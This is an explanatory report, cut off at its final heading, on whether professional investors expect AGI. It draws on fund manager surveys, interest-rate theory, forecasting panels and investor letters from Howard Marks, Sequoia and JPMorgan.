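# Do professional investors expect AGI? What they say and how they invest

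## What would show that an investor expects AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do it, though the exact threshold varies by source. The charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has long defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Transformative AI is a related idea, defined by its effect rather than by ability. It means AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) defines the benign version as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, compared with the usual 3% or so. At 3% the world economy doubles in roughly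 23 years, and at 30% in under three. Economists call growth on that scale explosive, and some set the threshold at 20%.

If AGI were a few years off, it would change the value of nearly everything professional investors own, so their views ought to be worth knowing. But their holdings may not show whether they expect AGI. A fund manager who owns a lot of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, may expect AGI, or may expect only that data centres will keep buying chips until 2028.

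### Who invests, and for whom

A share is a claim on part of a company's future profits, and its price is what buyers will pay for that claim today. A benchmark is the index that clients judge a fund against, such as the S&P 500, which tracks large American companies. A fund is overweight in a company that makes up a larger percentage of the fund than of the benchmark, and underweight if the percentage is smaller. Leverage means investing with borrowed money. Someone who invests $100 of their own and $100 they borrowed doubles their gains and losses, so a 50% fall in the price wipes out their own $100.

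Investors differ in what their clients want from them, and so in where a belief about AGI could show up at all.

| Investor | What clients want from it | Usual horizon | Where a belief in AGI could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index fund | A cheap copy of an index | None of its own | Nowhere |
| Active fund | Better returns than the benchmark, after fees | Quarterly reviews, records of three to five years | Overweights and underweights |
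| Hedge fund | Gains in rising and falling markets, often with leverage | Weeks to a few years | Large positions, including bets on falling prices |
| Pension fund | Enough money to pay pensions | Decades | The split between shares, bonds and private assets |
| Venture fund | Stakes in young private companies that may multiply in value | About ten years | The price it accepts for an AI lab |
| Lender | Interest, and the money back | The life of the loan | The length of the loan and the interest rate |
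| Bank analyst | Forecasts and ratings (the analyst manages no money) | Often the next twelve months | Published words and numbers |

How much an investor can gain or lose matters as much as the horizon. A lender gets back only its money and interest, however well the borrower does, so it thinks mainly about failure. A venture fund can lose only its stake and may make many times that. Suppose a fund gives AGI a one-in-ten chance, and thinks a lab's shares would be worth thirty times today's price if AGI arrives and nothing otherwise. On average, the fund would triple its money by buying them. The purchase makes sense even though the fund thinks AGI probably won't arrive, so a high price for a lab doesn't by itself show that the buyer expects AGI.

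### Four beliefs that people run together

People who say "the market" believes in AGI tend to mix four claims that each need their own evidence: that AI companies will earn high profits, that AI will raise productivity somewhat, that AI will make economic growth far faster than ever before, and that AGI will arrive by a specific date.

Share purchases bear most directly on the claim about profits. An active manager who goes overweight in a chipmaker will underperform the benchmark if the profits disappoint, so the position is some evidence that the manager expects those profits. It is not evidence that the manager expects AGI, because the chipmaker's earnings depend on how many chips customers buy and at what margin, and customers may want the chips for coding tools and advertising. An index fund's holding is not evidence of expected profits either, because the fund buys whatever the index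 contains.

Investors might also own AI shares as insurance. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) sets out a model in which investors fear that AI will destroy their other sources of income. They would like to own the companies responsible, but founders and early backers hold much of that equity, and some of those companies do not exist yet. Investors can insure themselves only partially, by buying shares in public AI companies, and their demand pushes up the price of those shares. An investor with this motive needs to think only that disruptive AI is possible and would be painful, not that it is likely, just as a homeowner can buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

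The claim about productivity needs different evidence. A growth forecast half a point above the old trend would support it, as would an overweight position in firms that use AI, such as banks, insurers and retailers whose costs would fall. Owning a chipmaker's shares would not, because chip sellers can prosper while their customers get little for the money. The reverse can also happen if competition among AI companies passes most of the benefit to users.

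An investor can expect very capable AI without expecting explosive growth. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 leading economists, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. On average, they gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030 that is close to AGI, in which AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. Their median forecast for American economic growth in that scenario was about 3.5% a year, compared with 2.5% when they did not assume any scenario. They cited the slow spread of new technology, shortages of power and chips, and ageing populations as limits on growth. Economists are not fund managers, but the same reasoning applies to investors. A modest growth forecast is good evidence that an investor does not expect explosive growth, but weak evidence that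 they do not expect AGI.

What would support a belief in explosive growth? Chow and colleagues proposed looking at long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be far richer in fifteen years have little reason to save now and good reason to borrow, so lenders must offer savers more and borrowers must pay more. The simplest version of the theory is

r = ρ + γg

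where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to someone who already has plenty. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Expected extinction pushes the same way, since nobody saves for a future they will not see. Share prices are a murkier signal, as Chow and colleagues note, because faster growth raises future profits and also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. On this reasoning the telling position is in bonds. An investor who expects explosive growth should borrow for long periods at fixed rates, or bet that long-term bonds will fall in price.

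Economists have since disputed the test. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) found that interest rates should rise even before transformative AI arrives, because households would compete to hold wealth when it does. In a newer model by the same economist, the safe interest rate instead drops to near zero while growth jumps from 2% to 11%, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares climbs from 6% to over 20%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The bond manager PIMCO also argues that AI could lower rates for some years, as worried people save more and want safe assets, even while it raises growth in the long run. So a fund that buys long-term bonds might still expect a growth boom.

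Actual interest rates don't make the simple test more reliable. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term US bond yields typically fell around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. Estimates of the long-run real rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) found that news about AI does not explain the rise. Better evidence that a single investor expects AGI is therefore an explicit forecast of growth at 20% or more, together with a position that loses money if growth stays ordinary.

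Belief in a named date for AGI is the hardest of the four beliefs to find in a portfolio, because few assets pay out when AGI arrives. The closest evidence would be a contract whose terms change on that day, and for years Microsoft had one with OpenAI. Under one clause, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Willison traces how the clause's test for AGI changed. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that AGI meant systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. That definition measured profits, the subject of the first belief, instead of machine intelligence. From October 2025 an independent panel was to verify any declaration of AGI.

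On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced new terms under which OpenAI's payments to it run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads this as the end of the AGI clause. If the two companies thought AGI was remote, they would have had little reason to remove the clause, though they may simply have disliked its reliance on a word that nobody could define.

Amazon's agreement in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI is no easier to interpret. Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes reported in *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* that the money could depend on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI. The technology news site GeekWire found in the filings that $35 billion of the total does depend on future events, that one of the milestones is redacted, and that the commitment lapses at the end of 2028. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief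 executive, indicated that the redacted milestone was not AGI.

Technology companies' spending on data centres, which many people treat as a bet that AGI will arrive by a particular date, is some evidence that the companies expect it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were spending more than $300 billion a year. It also gives the main objection, which is that a company may spend because it could not survive a rival getting there first. Such a company need only think AGI modestly probable, and need not expect it by any particular date. Better evidence would be a stated probability for a stated year, backed by a position that expires around then, such as an option (a right to buy or sell at a fixed price until a set day).

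### Why words and holdings come apart

Investors' stated beliefs about AGI often don't match their holdings, for ordinary reasons, so checking both may not settle whether they expect it.

A fund's holdings may reflect its benchmark and its rules as well as its manager's beliefs about AGI. When clients compare a fund with an index every quarter, the manager takes a risk by departing from that index. A bet on AGI in 2030 could trail the index for a dozen quarters before it paid off, and in the meantime clients may leave and the manager may lose the job. A manager's career is safer if the fund loses money when everyone else does than if it loses money alone. When AI companies make up a large part of the index, even a sceptic may hold them to stay near the benchmark. Client mandates, the written rules of a fund, narrow the choice further. For example, a fund may have to keep 60% of its money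 in shares whatever its manager thinks of the future.

What investors say can also be misleading. A letter to clients is partly an advertisement, so a firm selling an AI fund has reason to sound excited about AI. A bank analyst may cover AI companies for which the same bank arranges share sales and loans. Surveys of fund managers avoid some of these biases, but respondents risk nothing by giving a wrong answer.

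*Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2019; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2021) measured the gap directly. It studied individual clients of Vanguard, one of the world's largest fund companies. They were not professionals, but they had real money at stake, with an average of $520,000 each at Vanguard. Every two months from February 2017 to June 2020, Vanguard asked a sample of them what they expected from shares, bonds and the economy. The researchers matched 46,419 responses to the same people's accounts.

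People who expected more from shares did own more of them, but only a little more. Each extra percentage point of expected return over the next year went with about 0.7 percentage points more of the portfolio in shares. A standard model, which Robert Merton published in 1969, gives the benchmark:

share of portfolio in equities = (expected return − safe return) ÷ (γ × variance of returns)

Here γ measures dislike of risk. With γ at 4 and a standard deviation of 20% a year (a variance of 0.04), one extra point of expected return should add 1 ÷ (4 × 0.04), or 6.25 points. For the formula to give 0.7, γ would have to be about 36, but estimates from experiments are usually between 3 and 10.

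Careless answers explain part of the shortfall. The survey measured each person's expectation in two ways, and using both to correct for error raised the figure to about 1.2. Taxes on gains, inattention, infrequent trading and lack of confidence explained much of the rest. The response reached 3.6, with a wide margin of error, among people who traded often, logged in often, felt extremely confident and held tax-advantaged accounts. A change in expectations did not predict when someone would trade, but it did predict the direction and size of the trades they made. After the researchers accounted for expected returns on shares, expected economic growth had no significant effect on how much people held in shares. This last result matters most for AGI, because a person could expect a boom and own no more shares than someone who did not.

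Professionals respond more strongly to their expectations, but still much less than a standard model implies. Dahlquist and Ibert (2024), in *Equity Return Expectations and Portfolios*, compared the published forecasts of 22 large asset managers with the holdings of their allocation funds, which mix shares and bonds. When a firm's forecast of the return on American shares over bonds was one percentage point higher, its funds held two to four percentage points more of their assets in American shares. The model implied about 18. The response roughly halved after accounting for fixed differences between funds, including their mandates. The data covered each firm's official forecast but not the opinion of the person running the fund. These funds may also have been the freest to change their holdings, so a typical fund may respond less.

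Suppose a firm comes to expect AGI and raises its forecast for American shares by five percentage points a year. If the same pattern held for so large a change, its allocation funds would shift by 10 to 20 points, compared with about 90 in the model. A firm like this could therefore be quite confident that AGI is coming and still tilt only slightly towards shares, and the absence of a tilt is weak evidence of disbelief. A hedge fund with no benchmark and few rules is freer to act on its beliefs, so its holdings are stronger evidence of what it expects.

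## What do fund managers say in surveys?

In its closely watched Global Fund Manager Survey, Bank of America asks professional investors every month where they have put their money and what worries them. Since 2025, many of the questions have been about AI. The answers are a good record of what managers think of AI share prices and companies' spending on data centres, but they reveal very little about managers' views on AGI, because the bank doesn't ask about it.

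### How the Bank of America survey works

Investors volunteer for the panel and receive the full results for each month they take part. *In It to Win It* (Hartnett and Shelekhin, 2026), the bank's report on its May 2026 survey, describes the 170 people who answered the global questions. They included 75 portfolio managers, 53 asset allocators, strategists and economists, and 30 chief investment officers. Eighty ran mutual funds or similar products, and 43 ran money for institutions such as pension funds and insurers. Only 13 worked at hedge funds or on desks that trade a firm's own money, so the panel has few of the investors who are freest to act on an unusual belief. Together the 170 controlled $461 billion, though 31 controlled no money directly.

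The bank also asks respondents how far ahead they are looking. In May 2026, 51 answered three months or less and 50 answered twelve months or more, and the average was a little over seven months. The average in the March 2025 survey was 7.3 months, according to BofA Securities' *Bull Crash* (2025). A manager who expects AGI in 2030 could therefore answer a question about the next seven months the same way as a sceptic.

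One regular survey measure, "net overweight", is the percentage of managers who are overweight in something minus the percentage who are underweight. If 50 managers in 100 are overweight technology shares, 13 are underweight and the rest are neutral, the net figure is 37%. The measure counts managers rather than dollars, so a fund slightly above its benchmark counts as much as one far above it.

A tail risk is an unlikely event that would do great damage to markets. The bank asks "What do you consider the biggest 'tail risk'?" and each manager picks one item from a list. EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026) reported that 34% picked an AI bubble in November 2026. That figure is the share of managers who feared a bubble more than anything else on the list, not the probability they gave to a crash.

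When asked to name the "most crowded trade", managers pick the position they think too many investors already hold. Crowded trades are risky because everyone may try to sell at once. The question is about other people's portfolios, so a manager can answer it without revealing anything about their own.

### Spending on AI

In November 2026 managers turned against AI capital spending, which is spending on chips, data centres and power for AI. The net overweight in technology fell to 12% from 37% in October, the largest monthly cut since June 2006, according to a Reuters report on the survey of 169 investors (John, 2026). Just over half (52%) expected a hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months. Hyperscalers are companies that build and run very large data centres, such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. A record 38% thought companies were investing too much. Only 3% predicted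 a recession, so most managers seem to have expected AI spending to slow without dragging the economy down. Technology shares had already fallen in the weeks before the survey. The bank publishes its results around the middle of each month, so December's were not yet out on 5 December.

Opinion had moved quickly. In July, 61% of managers thought hyperscalers would not cut spending that year and 28% thought they would (Cyprus Mail, 2026). In August, the share expecting no cut rose to 71% (Jones, 2026, *Investors shrug off AI fears and turn bullish in August*). By October, the bank was asking about the following six months instead, and 30% of managers expected a cut (金融界, 2026, *美银调查拉响“拥挤警报”*). That share had risen 22 points by November.

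Investors were already uneasy about the amount of spending in November 2025, when they said for the first time in 20 years that companies were overinvesting, according to investingLive's *BofA FMS* (2025). Cingari's *AI Spending Bubble Fear Just Hit An All-Time High, BofA Survey Shows* (2026) reports that the share who thought so reached almost a third in February 2026, a record at the time, and that the share who wanted companies to spend more fell from 34% to 20% in a month. In November 2026 only 16% wanted more capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026).

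Managers have also begun to worry about how companies pay for this spending. The bank asks them for the most likely source of a systemic credit event, meaning a default that spreads through the financial system. In February 2026, 43% named private equity and private credit (loans made by funds instead of banks), and 30% named hyperscaler spending. That share fell to 17% in April and doubled to 34% in May. Baxter reported in *Revealed* (2026) that hyperscaler spending was the most common answer by July. In November, 38% named hyperscalers' bonds and 30% named private credit.

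These answers don't mean that fund managers disbelieve in AGI. A hyperscaler could borrow too much and default even if the technology worked, for instance because a rival won most of the customers.

### Are AI shares in a bubble?

Managers have disagreed for more than a year about whether AI shares are in a bubble. In August 2025, a small majority said they were not (interactive investor, *Fund managers stay bullish despite tariff and AI fears*, 2025). Three months later, a small majority said they were (Jones, *Fund managers remain bullish despite bubble fears and overvalued markets*, 2025). The table shows these answers alongside those on tail risk and crowding. A dash means the source gives no figure.

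| Survey | AI shares in a bubble? | AI bubble is the biggest tail risk | Most crowded trade | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 41% yes, 52% no | 14% | "Magnificent Seven" US technology shares | interactive investor |
| November 2025 | 53% yes | 45% | Magnificent Seven, 54% | Jones |
| February 2026 | 44% yes, 45% no | 25% | Gold, 50% | Cingari |
| May 2026 | 40% yes, 50% no | 11% | Semiconductors, 73% | Hartnett and Shelekhin |
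| July 2026 | 43% yes, 48% no | 45% | Semiconductors, 82% | Baxter; Cyprus Mail |
| August 2026 | – | 32% | Semiconductors, 53% | Jones |
| October 2026 | 45% yes, 42% no | Second place | Semiconductors | 金融界 |

Answers to the bubble question have changed less than the headlines about them suggest. With about 170 respondents, chance alone could shift a figure near 50% by about seven points in either direction, even if the panel were a random sample of managers, which it is not. July's 48% to 43% lead is therefore close to a tie, and so is October's result. The October question may also have been slightly different, since 金融界 says it was about an AI bubble in 2027. November's 25-point fall in the technology overweight is too large to be due to chance.

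The tail-risk answers change much more, mostly because other fears rise and fall. In March 2025 only 2% of managers named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk, while 55% named a trade war that would cause a global recession. In May 2026, when inflation and war were the main worries, only 11% named an AI bubble, although 40% of the same panel thought AI shares were in one. An AI bubble lost first place again in September 2026, when a third of managers named a surge in bond yields, according to Investment Week's *Fund managers view spike in bond yields as biggest tail risk* (2026).

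### Owning what you call a bubble

Managers often seem to hold the shares they warn about. Jeroen Blokland, an investment researcher and former fund manager, complained about this in a column on an earlier survey, probably from 2023. Managers were then more overweight technology than at any time since December 2021, yet 55% called big technology shares the most crowded trade and only 54% expected AI to raise profits over the next two years. Given how much technology they owned, Blokland would have expected 95% to predict higher profits from AI.

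Part of the contradiction comes from combining different managers' answers. In May 2026, technology was net 33% overweight, so at least 33% of managers were overweight, and 73% called semiconductors the most crowded trade. Those figures add up to 106%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 6% were in both groups, and probably many more. But the published totals don't show whether any of the 40% who saw a bubble were also among the 33% or more who were overweight technology.

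Still, a manager could sensibly believe AI shares are in a bubble and hold them anyway. Prices in a bubble can rise for years, and a fund that sells early falls behind its benchmark. Someone with a seven-month horizon may plan to hold the shares while they rise and sell before they fall, though not everyone can do this. The manager may also think that AI shares as a group cost too much but a few are still good value. Goldman Sachs data cited by 金融界 fit this pattern. In early October 2026 hedge funds were net sellers of technology shares, but the Magnificent Seven's share of their exposure to American shares had risen from 14% in June to a record 22%.

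In July, a record 82% of managers called semiconductors the most crowded trade. Some trimmed their technology holdings as protection, but none reported being short the sector (betting that it would fall). Even after November's large cut, more managers were overweight technology than underweight. Their cash was down to 3.6% of assets, which the bank calls "uber-low", and the Nasdaq, an American index full of technology companies, tied for first place when they chose the best index for 2027, according to Paperjam's *IA*. Most had reduced their bet on technology without reversing it. Investors might do that after a run of high prices whether they expect AGI soon or never think about it.

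### Has the bank asked about AGI?

Neither the March 2025 report nor the May 2026 report contains a question about AGI, and press accounts of the later surveys mention none. The AI section of the May 2026 report has one question, "Do you think that AI stocks are in a bubble?" That month's list of tail risks included an AI bubble but no risks from very capable AI, such as mass unemployment caused by AGI.

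The bank's questions about the economy come closer to asking about AGI. In November 2025, 53% of managers thought that AI was already increasing productivity, and another 15% expected it to start in 2026. These answers don't show how large the increase is, so someone who expects an extra 0.2% a year could give the same answer as someone who expects an extra 20%.

The question on growth has the same limit. Managers choose among four descriptions of the world economy over the next twelve months, and the most optimistic about growth is "above-trend". In August 2026, 43% expected a "boom", which the bank defines as above-trend growth with above-trend inflation. That was the highest share since February 2022, but growth of 3.5% and growth of 30% would both count as above-trend. Another 49% expected stagflation, which combines high inflation with below-trend growth, so about half the panel can't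 have expected explosive growth within a year, though the question doesn't cover what managers expected for later years such as 2030.

Managers' bond positions look at first like stronger evidence. In the simplest theory, an investor who expects explosive growth should avoid long-term bonds. In May 2026, a net 44% of managers were underweight bonds, the most since June 2022. When asked where the yield on 30-year US government bonds would go if it moved a lot, 62% chose a rise above 6% and 20% chose a fall below 4%.

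The rest of the May survey suggests that managers avoided bonds for a more ordinary reason, which was fear of inflation. A net 66% of managers expected inflation to rise, and a net 14% expected the world economy to weaken. Hartnett and Shelekhin link the fear of higher yields to a central bank that reacts too slowly to inflation. As worries about inflation faded, managers moved back towards bonds, and by November they were the least underweight in a year. Managers who avoided bonds because they expected AGI would have had little reason to return.

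### Surveys of institutions

In early 2026 the American asset manager Nuveen polled 800 institutions with nearly $17 trillion between them. Three-quarters believed that AI would bring what BriefGlance's *Investors Rewrite Playbook on AI, Geopolitics, and Energy Shifts* (2026) calls a "profound increase in economic productivity", and 96% were investing in AI-related opportunities. Of those investing, 39% thought the biggest opportunity was in producing and delivering energy.

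It is hard to know what the 75% meant by "profound". They could have meant half a point of extra growth a year, which would be a large gain by the standards of recent decades, or a transformed economy. The 96% figure doesn't help much, since almost any institution that owns a broad range of shares owns some AI companies. Investors could prefer energy because they expect data centres to need a lot of power, however capable the models turn out to be.

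The consulting firm BCG asked more precise questions for its report *Investors Believe in AI—Now They Want Results* (2026). It surveyed 544 institutional investors in 16 countries between 23 March and 10 April. About nine in ten were portfolio managers or analysts at investing firms. BCG asked them to look as far ahead as the end of 2028, which is late enough to matter to someone who thinks AGI is close.

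On balance, the fund managers expected AI to help the economy but hurt workers. The share who thought it would raise economic growth in their region over the next 24 months was 49 percentage points larger than the share who thought it would lower growth. The share who expected it to worsen unemployment was 59 points larger than the share who expected it to reduce unemployment. These figures show only the direction of the expected effects, which could be small or huge.

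BCG asked investors to forecast the level of a stock index at the end of 2028, and used their answers to work out the yearly return including dividends. The average return was in single digits in every region, which BCG calls "muted". Most investors (56%) thought the market was too optimistic about AI, and 15% thought it too pessimistic. Only 22% saw AI as a source of lasting advantage for the companies that use it, while 39% saw it mainly as a way to become more efficient.

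This is the best evidence in any of these surveys that institutional investors do not expect AI to cause a leap in profits by 2028. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because an investor might expect AGI in 2028 but think that share prices already reflect it, or that customers will get the gains because of competition. Still, if many respondents had expected growth of 20% or 30% a year to begin within three years, their forecasts would probably have differed more from those in BCG's earlier surveys, which go back to 2010.

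### The "breakthrough" that 96% expect

The smallest survey produced the most dramatic result. Robocap, a London firm that runs a fund of robotics and AI shares, paid the research company Pureprofile to question 100 senior investors online in May 2026. The investors worked at pension funds, insurers, wealth managers and family offices, which manage rich families' money. According to Cheesley's *Pro Investors Think AI-Induced Growth Booster Is Close* (2026), 96% believed that a tenfold increase in computing power at the five big American AI developers would "deliver a breakthrough in what AI can achieve".

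Reports of the survey don't define "breakthrough", so the word might cover a model that writes much better software as well as AGI. Respondents also didn't forecast the tenfold increase themselves, because it was part of the question. Robocap has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells an AI fund. That 96% of respondents agreed on an uncertain question about technology suggests that the question was easy to agree with.

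Respondents also expected productivity gains from AI to account for an average of 22% of global growth in 2026, rising to 30% in three years. A hasty reader could take this for growth of 22% a year, which would count as explosive. It is a share of growth. If the world economy grows by about 3%, then AI's contribution is

0.22 × 3% ≈ 0.7 percentage points

and the other 2.3 points come from everything else. Suppose that those 2.3 points stay the same and AI's share rises to 30%. Total growth would then be 2.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 3.3% a year, with AI supplying one point of it. About a fifth of respondents thought that the share could reach 40% or more, and at 40% the same sum gives growth of 3.9%. For the world economy to grow by 20% a year, AI's share would have to be nearly 90%.

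So the investors were almost unanimous about a breakthrough, but their estimates of its economic effect were within the range of conventional forecasts. They may not have worked out what their percentages implied, since few people think about growth in shares of a total. Even so, their answers don't support the idea that professional investors expect explosive growth.

### A panel that does give dates

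The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the survey of economists described earlier, directly asks a regular panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists about AGI. It puts the same questions to superforecasters, people with an excellent record at predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, overlapping with Bank of America's May survey.

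The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system could cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Those who thought this would happen also gave the year they expected it.

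The median expert put the probability at 80%. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

An investor who agreed with the median expert would have little reason to change a portfolio with a seven-month horizon, or even one that runs to 2028. That could explain why AGI doesn't come up in the investor surveys. AGI would also be absent if managers had never considered it, or if they expected it in 2029 and nobody asked them.

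The experts' dates may be too late. The same panel's median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May 2026, before the survey had closed, the research group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, almost reaching the year-end forecast.

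## What do fund letters and bank research say about AGI?

Bank of America doesn't ask fund managers about AGI, but investors can raise it themselves when they write to clients. A mention alone is weak evidence that the writer expects AGI. A date or a probability is stronger evidence, and a changed forecast of growth or returns is the strongest of the three, because clients use those forecasts to decide what to own. Several well-known investors wrote about very capable AI in 2025 and 2026, but few of them changed a forecast because of AGI.

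### Howard Marks on AI

Howard Marks co-founded Oaktree, an American firm best known for buying the debt of troubled companies, and his memos to clients are widely read. In *Is It a Bubble?*, Marks (2025) defined AGI as "a machine capable of doing anything the human brain can do" and asked whether anyone would achieve it, but gave no date or probability. He raised the question while discussing whether AI chips will stay useful long enough for borrowers to repay the loans they used to buy them.

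Later in the memo, Marks quoted the economist Anton Korinek, who had called the industry's spending "a bet on A.G.I. or bust". Marks replied that a technology equal to the human brain should be worth a lot, "but isn't it well beyond calculation?" This matters to him because he is a value investor, someone who compares an asset's price with an estimate of its worth. Value investors can't judge whether an AI company is cheap if they can't estimate what AGI is worth.

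Marks also distrusts the common practice of getting around the problem by pointing to a small chance of an enormous payoff, which he calls "lottery-ticket thinking". Suppose someone could buy all of Etched, a young chip company, for the $120 million it raised in 2024, and that it would be worth $1 trillion if it succeeded. A one-in-a-thousand chance of success would give an expected value of $1 billion, more than eight times the price. Marks accepts that leading venture investors do well with this approach, but warns that people stop checking whether the probability is reasonable when the prize is a trillion dollars. The warning applies more strongly to AGI, whose payoff could be large enough to justify almost any price.

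Marks returned to the subject less than three months after his December memo. His son, a venture investor, had told him that so much had happened that the memo needed updating (龙, *霍华德·马克斯：AI改变了我的判断*). *AI Hurtles Ahead* (Marks, 2026) describes three levels of AI: chatbots that answer questions, models that use tools as instructed, and agents that take a goal, do the work and check it. Marks wrote that AI had now reached the third level, which made it a replacement for labour as well as an aid. He thought people were more likely to underestimate its potential than to exaggerate it.

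The February memo doesn't use the term AGI. The closest it comes to giving a date is in an excerpt from a blog post quoting Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who thought AI might be one to two years from building its successors on its own. Marks then repeated his December advice word for word: "A moderate position, applied with selectivity and prudence, seems like the best approach."

Much of the memo's account of AI came from a tutorial written by Claude, Anthropic's model, so that account is not independent of the companies Marks was assessing. As Marks himself noticed, one consequence was that the tutorial argued that the technology was real and demand was growing but didn't address whether AI assets were worth their prices.

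Marks's advice may have stayed the same partly because he doubts that replacing workers would make the economy boom. In a postscript to the December memo, he treated output as hours worked multiplied by output per hour. If AI doubled output per hour while people worked half as many hours, total output wouldn't change. He also asked who would buy the extra goods if many people lost their jobs. This worry is weaker, since the owners of AI would have more to spend or invest, and governments could tax them. Still, Marks called the outlook for employment "terrifying", so he expects AI to have large effects even though he doesn't forecast explosive growth.

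Oaktree is a lender, so it has less to gain from AGI than a venture fund does. But Marks disclosed that Oaktree had invested in a few data centres and that its parent, Brookfield, was raising a $10 billion fund for AI infrastructure. Those interests give Marks a reason to be enthusiastic about AI, which makes his caution somewhat more credible.

Marks's interest in AI has kept growing. He began his January memo, *On Bubble Watch* (Marks, 2025), by recalling his warning about internet shares 25 years earlier. In July 2026 he said on a podcast that he had raised his opinion of AI and that nothing, including the internet, had ever seemed so hard to predict.

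In his latest memo, dated 11 November 2026, he put numbers on that difficulty. Marks, in *A Layman Thinks About AI*, pointed out that an investor with a 60% chance of being right about each of four independent things has only a 13% chance of being right about all four. He then listed six things that an AI investor must get at least roughly right: the technology, the demand for computing, the competition, who benefits, the financing and the timing. At 60% each, the same sum gives

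0.6⁶ ≈ 5%

The true figure is probably higher, because the six are linked. For example, if AI became able to do most work, demand for computing would probably be high too. But the calculation helps explain why someone so impressed by AI would recommend only a moderate position. Marks still thinks AI is too important for investors to ignore.

### Venture investors who say AGI is here

Some venture investors have been much bolder. In *2026: This is AGI*, Grady and Huang (2026), two partners at the large Californian venture firm Sequoia Capital, announced on 14 January that "AGI is here, now". They recalled that when they asked leading researchers to define AGI, they were told that each had a different definition. They called long-horizon agents, which can work on a task for a long time without help, "functionally AGI", and gave coding agents as the first example.

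This is a lower threshold than being able to do nearly all intellectual work. A coding agent might finish a programmer's tasks for the day but be unable to run a company. So an investor could agree with Grady and Huang and still expect ordinary economic growth.

Sequoia's advice to founders also assumes that change will take time. According to Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026), Grady told founders and researchers at the firm's April event to exploit the gap between what models can do and what America's 500 largest companies have put to use. Founders can profit from that gap only while large companies are slow to adopt AI. Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey also gave slow adoption as one reason for expecting modest growth even if AI came close to AGI.

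Sequoia has a strong commercial interest in what it says, because it makes money when young companies rise in value and competes with other firms to invest in them. Grady and Huang were addressing founders when they wrote, "Your dreams for 2030 just became possible for 2026." The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders* reports that the firm declined to invest in Etched, the chip company in Marks's example, in 2023, then courted its founders intensely during a later funding round. That is good evidence that Sequoia takes AI more seriously than it did, but not that it expects AGI in the stricter sense.

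One hedge fund, Situational Awareness, builds AGI into its valuations. Its letter of 24 November 2026 forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic could together have more than $1 trillion in annualised revenue by the end of 2027, according to 虎嗅网's *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026).

### AI as an investment boom

JPMorgan's research treats AI mainly as a source of corporate spending and profits, neither of which requires AGI. 中金在线's *摩根大通2027年展望* (2026) reports that the bank's 2027 outlook, published on 2 December 2026, predicted that an AI "supercycle" was far from over and that strong profits would keep supporting shares. The bank made this forecast despite sharp falls in AI-related assets and a return to rising interest rates, and it named tighter monetary policy as the biggest risk.

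The bank's asset-management arm has written at more length about how to invest in AI. In *AI-conscious asset allocation* (September 2026), Cembalest, Gross and colleagues compare AI investment with earlier booms in capital investment, with historical cases in an appendix. They recommend choosing AI companies carefully, spreading AI risk across different kinds of asset, and rethinking old assumptions about diversification. The advice on diversification is a real change, but it is based on AI investments having tended to rise together, not on a probability of AGI.

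Marks also looked to history, quoting a *Wired* article on American radio and aviation shares, which lost 97% and 96% of their value after 1929 even though both technologies succeeded. If AI resembles them, investors should worry about overbuilding and high prices. But people who expect AGI think AI will differ from earlier inventions because it can do the work of the people who would otherwise use it. Marks also calls AI different "in kind", but he still expects the usual losses from overinvestment.

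JPMorgan also has a financial interest in the advice. Cembalest and colleagues favour active investing in public and private shares, and the bank sells active funds of both kinds. A client who concluded that nobody can pick the winners might buy a cheap index fund instead.

### The numbers that pension funds use

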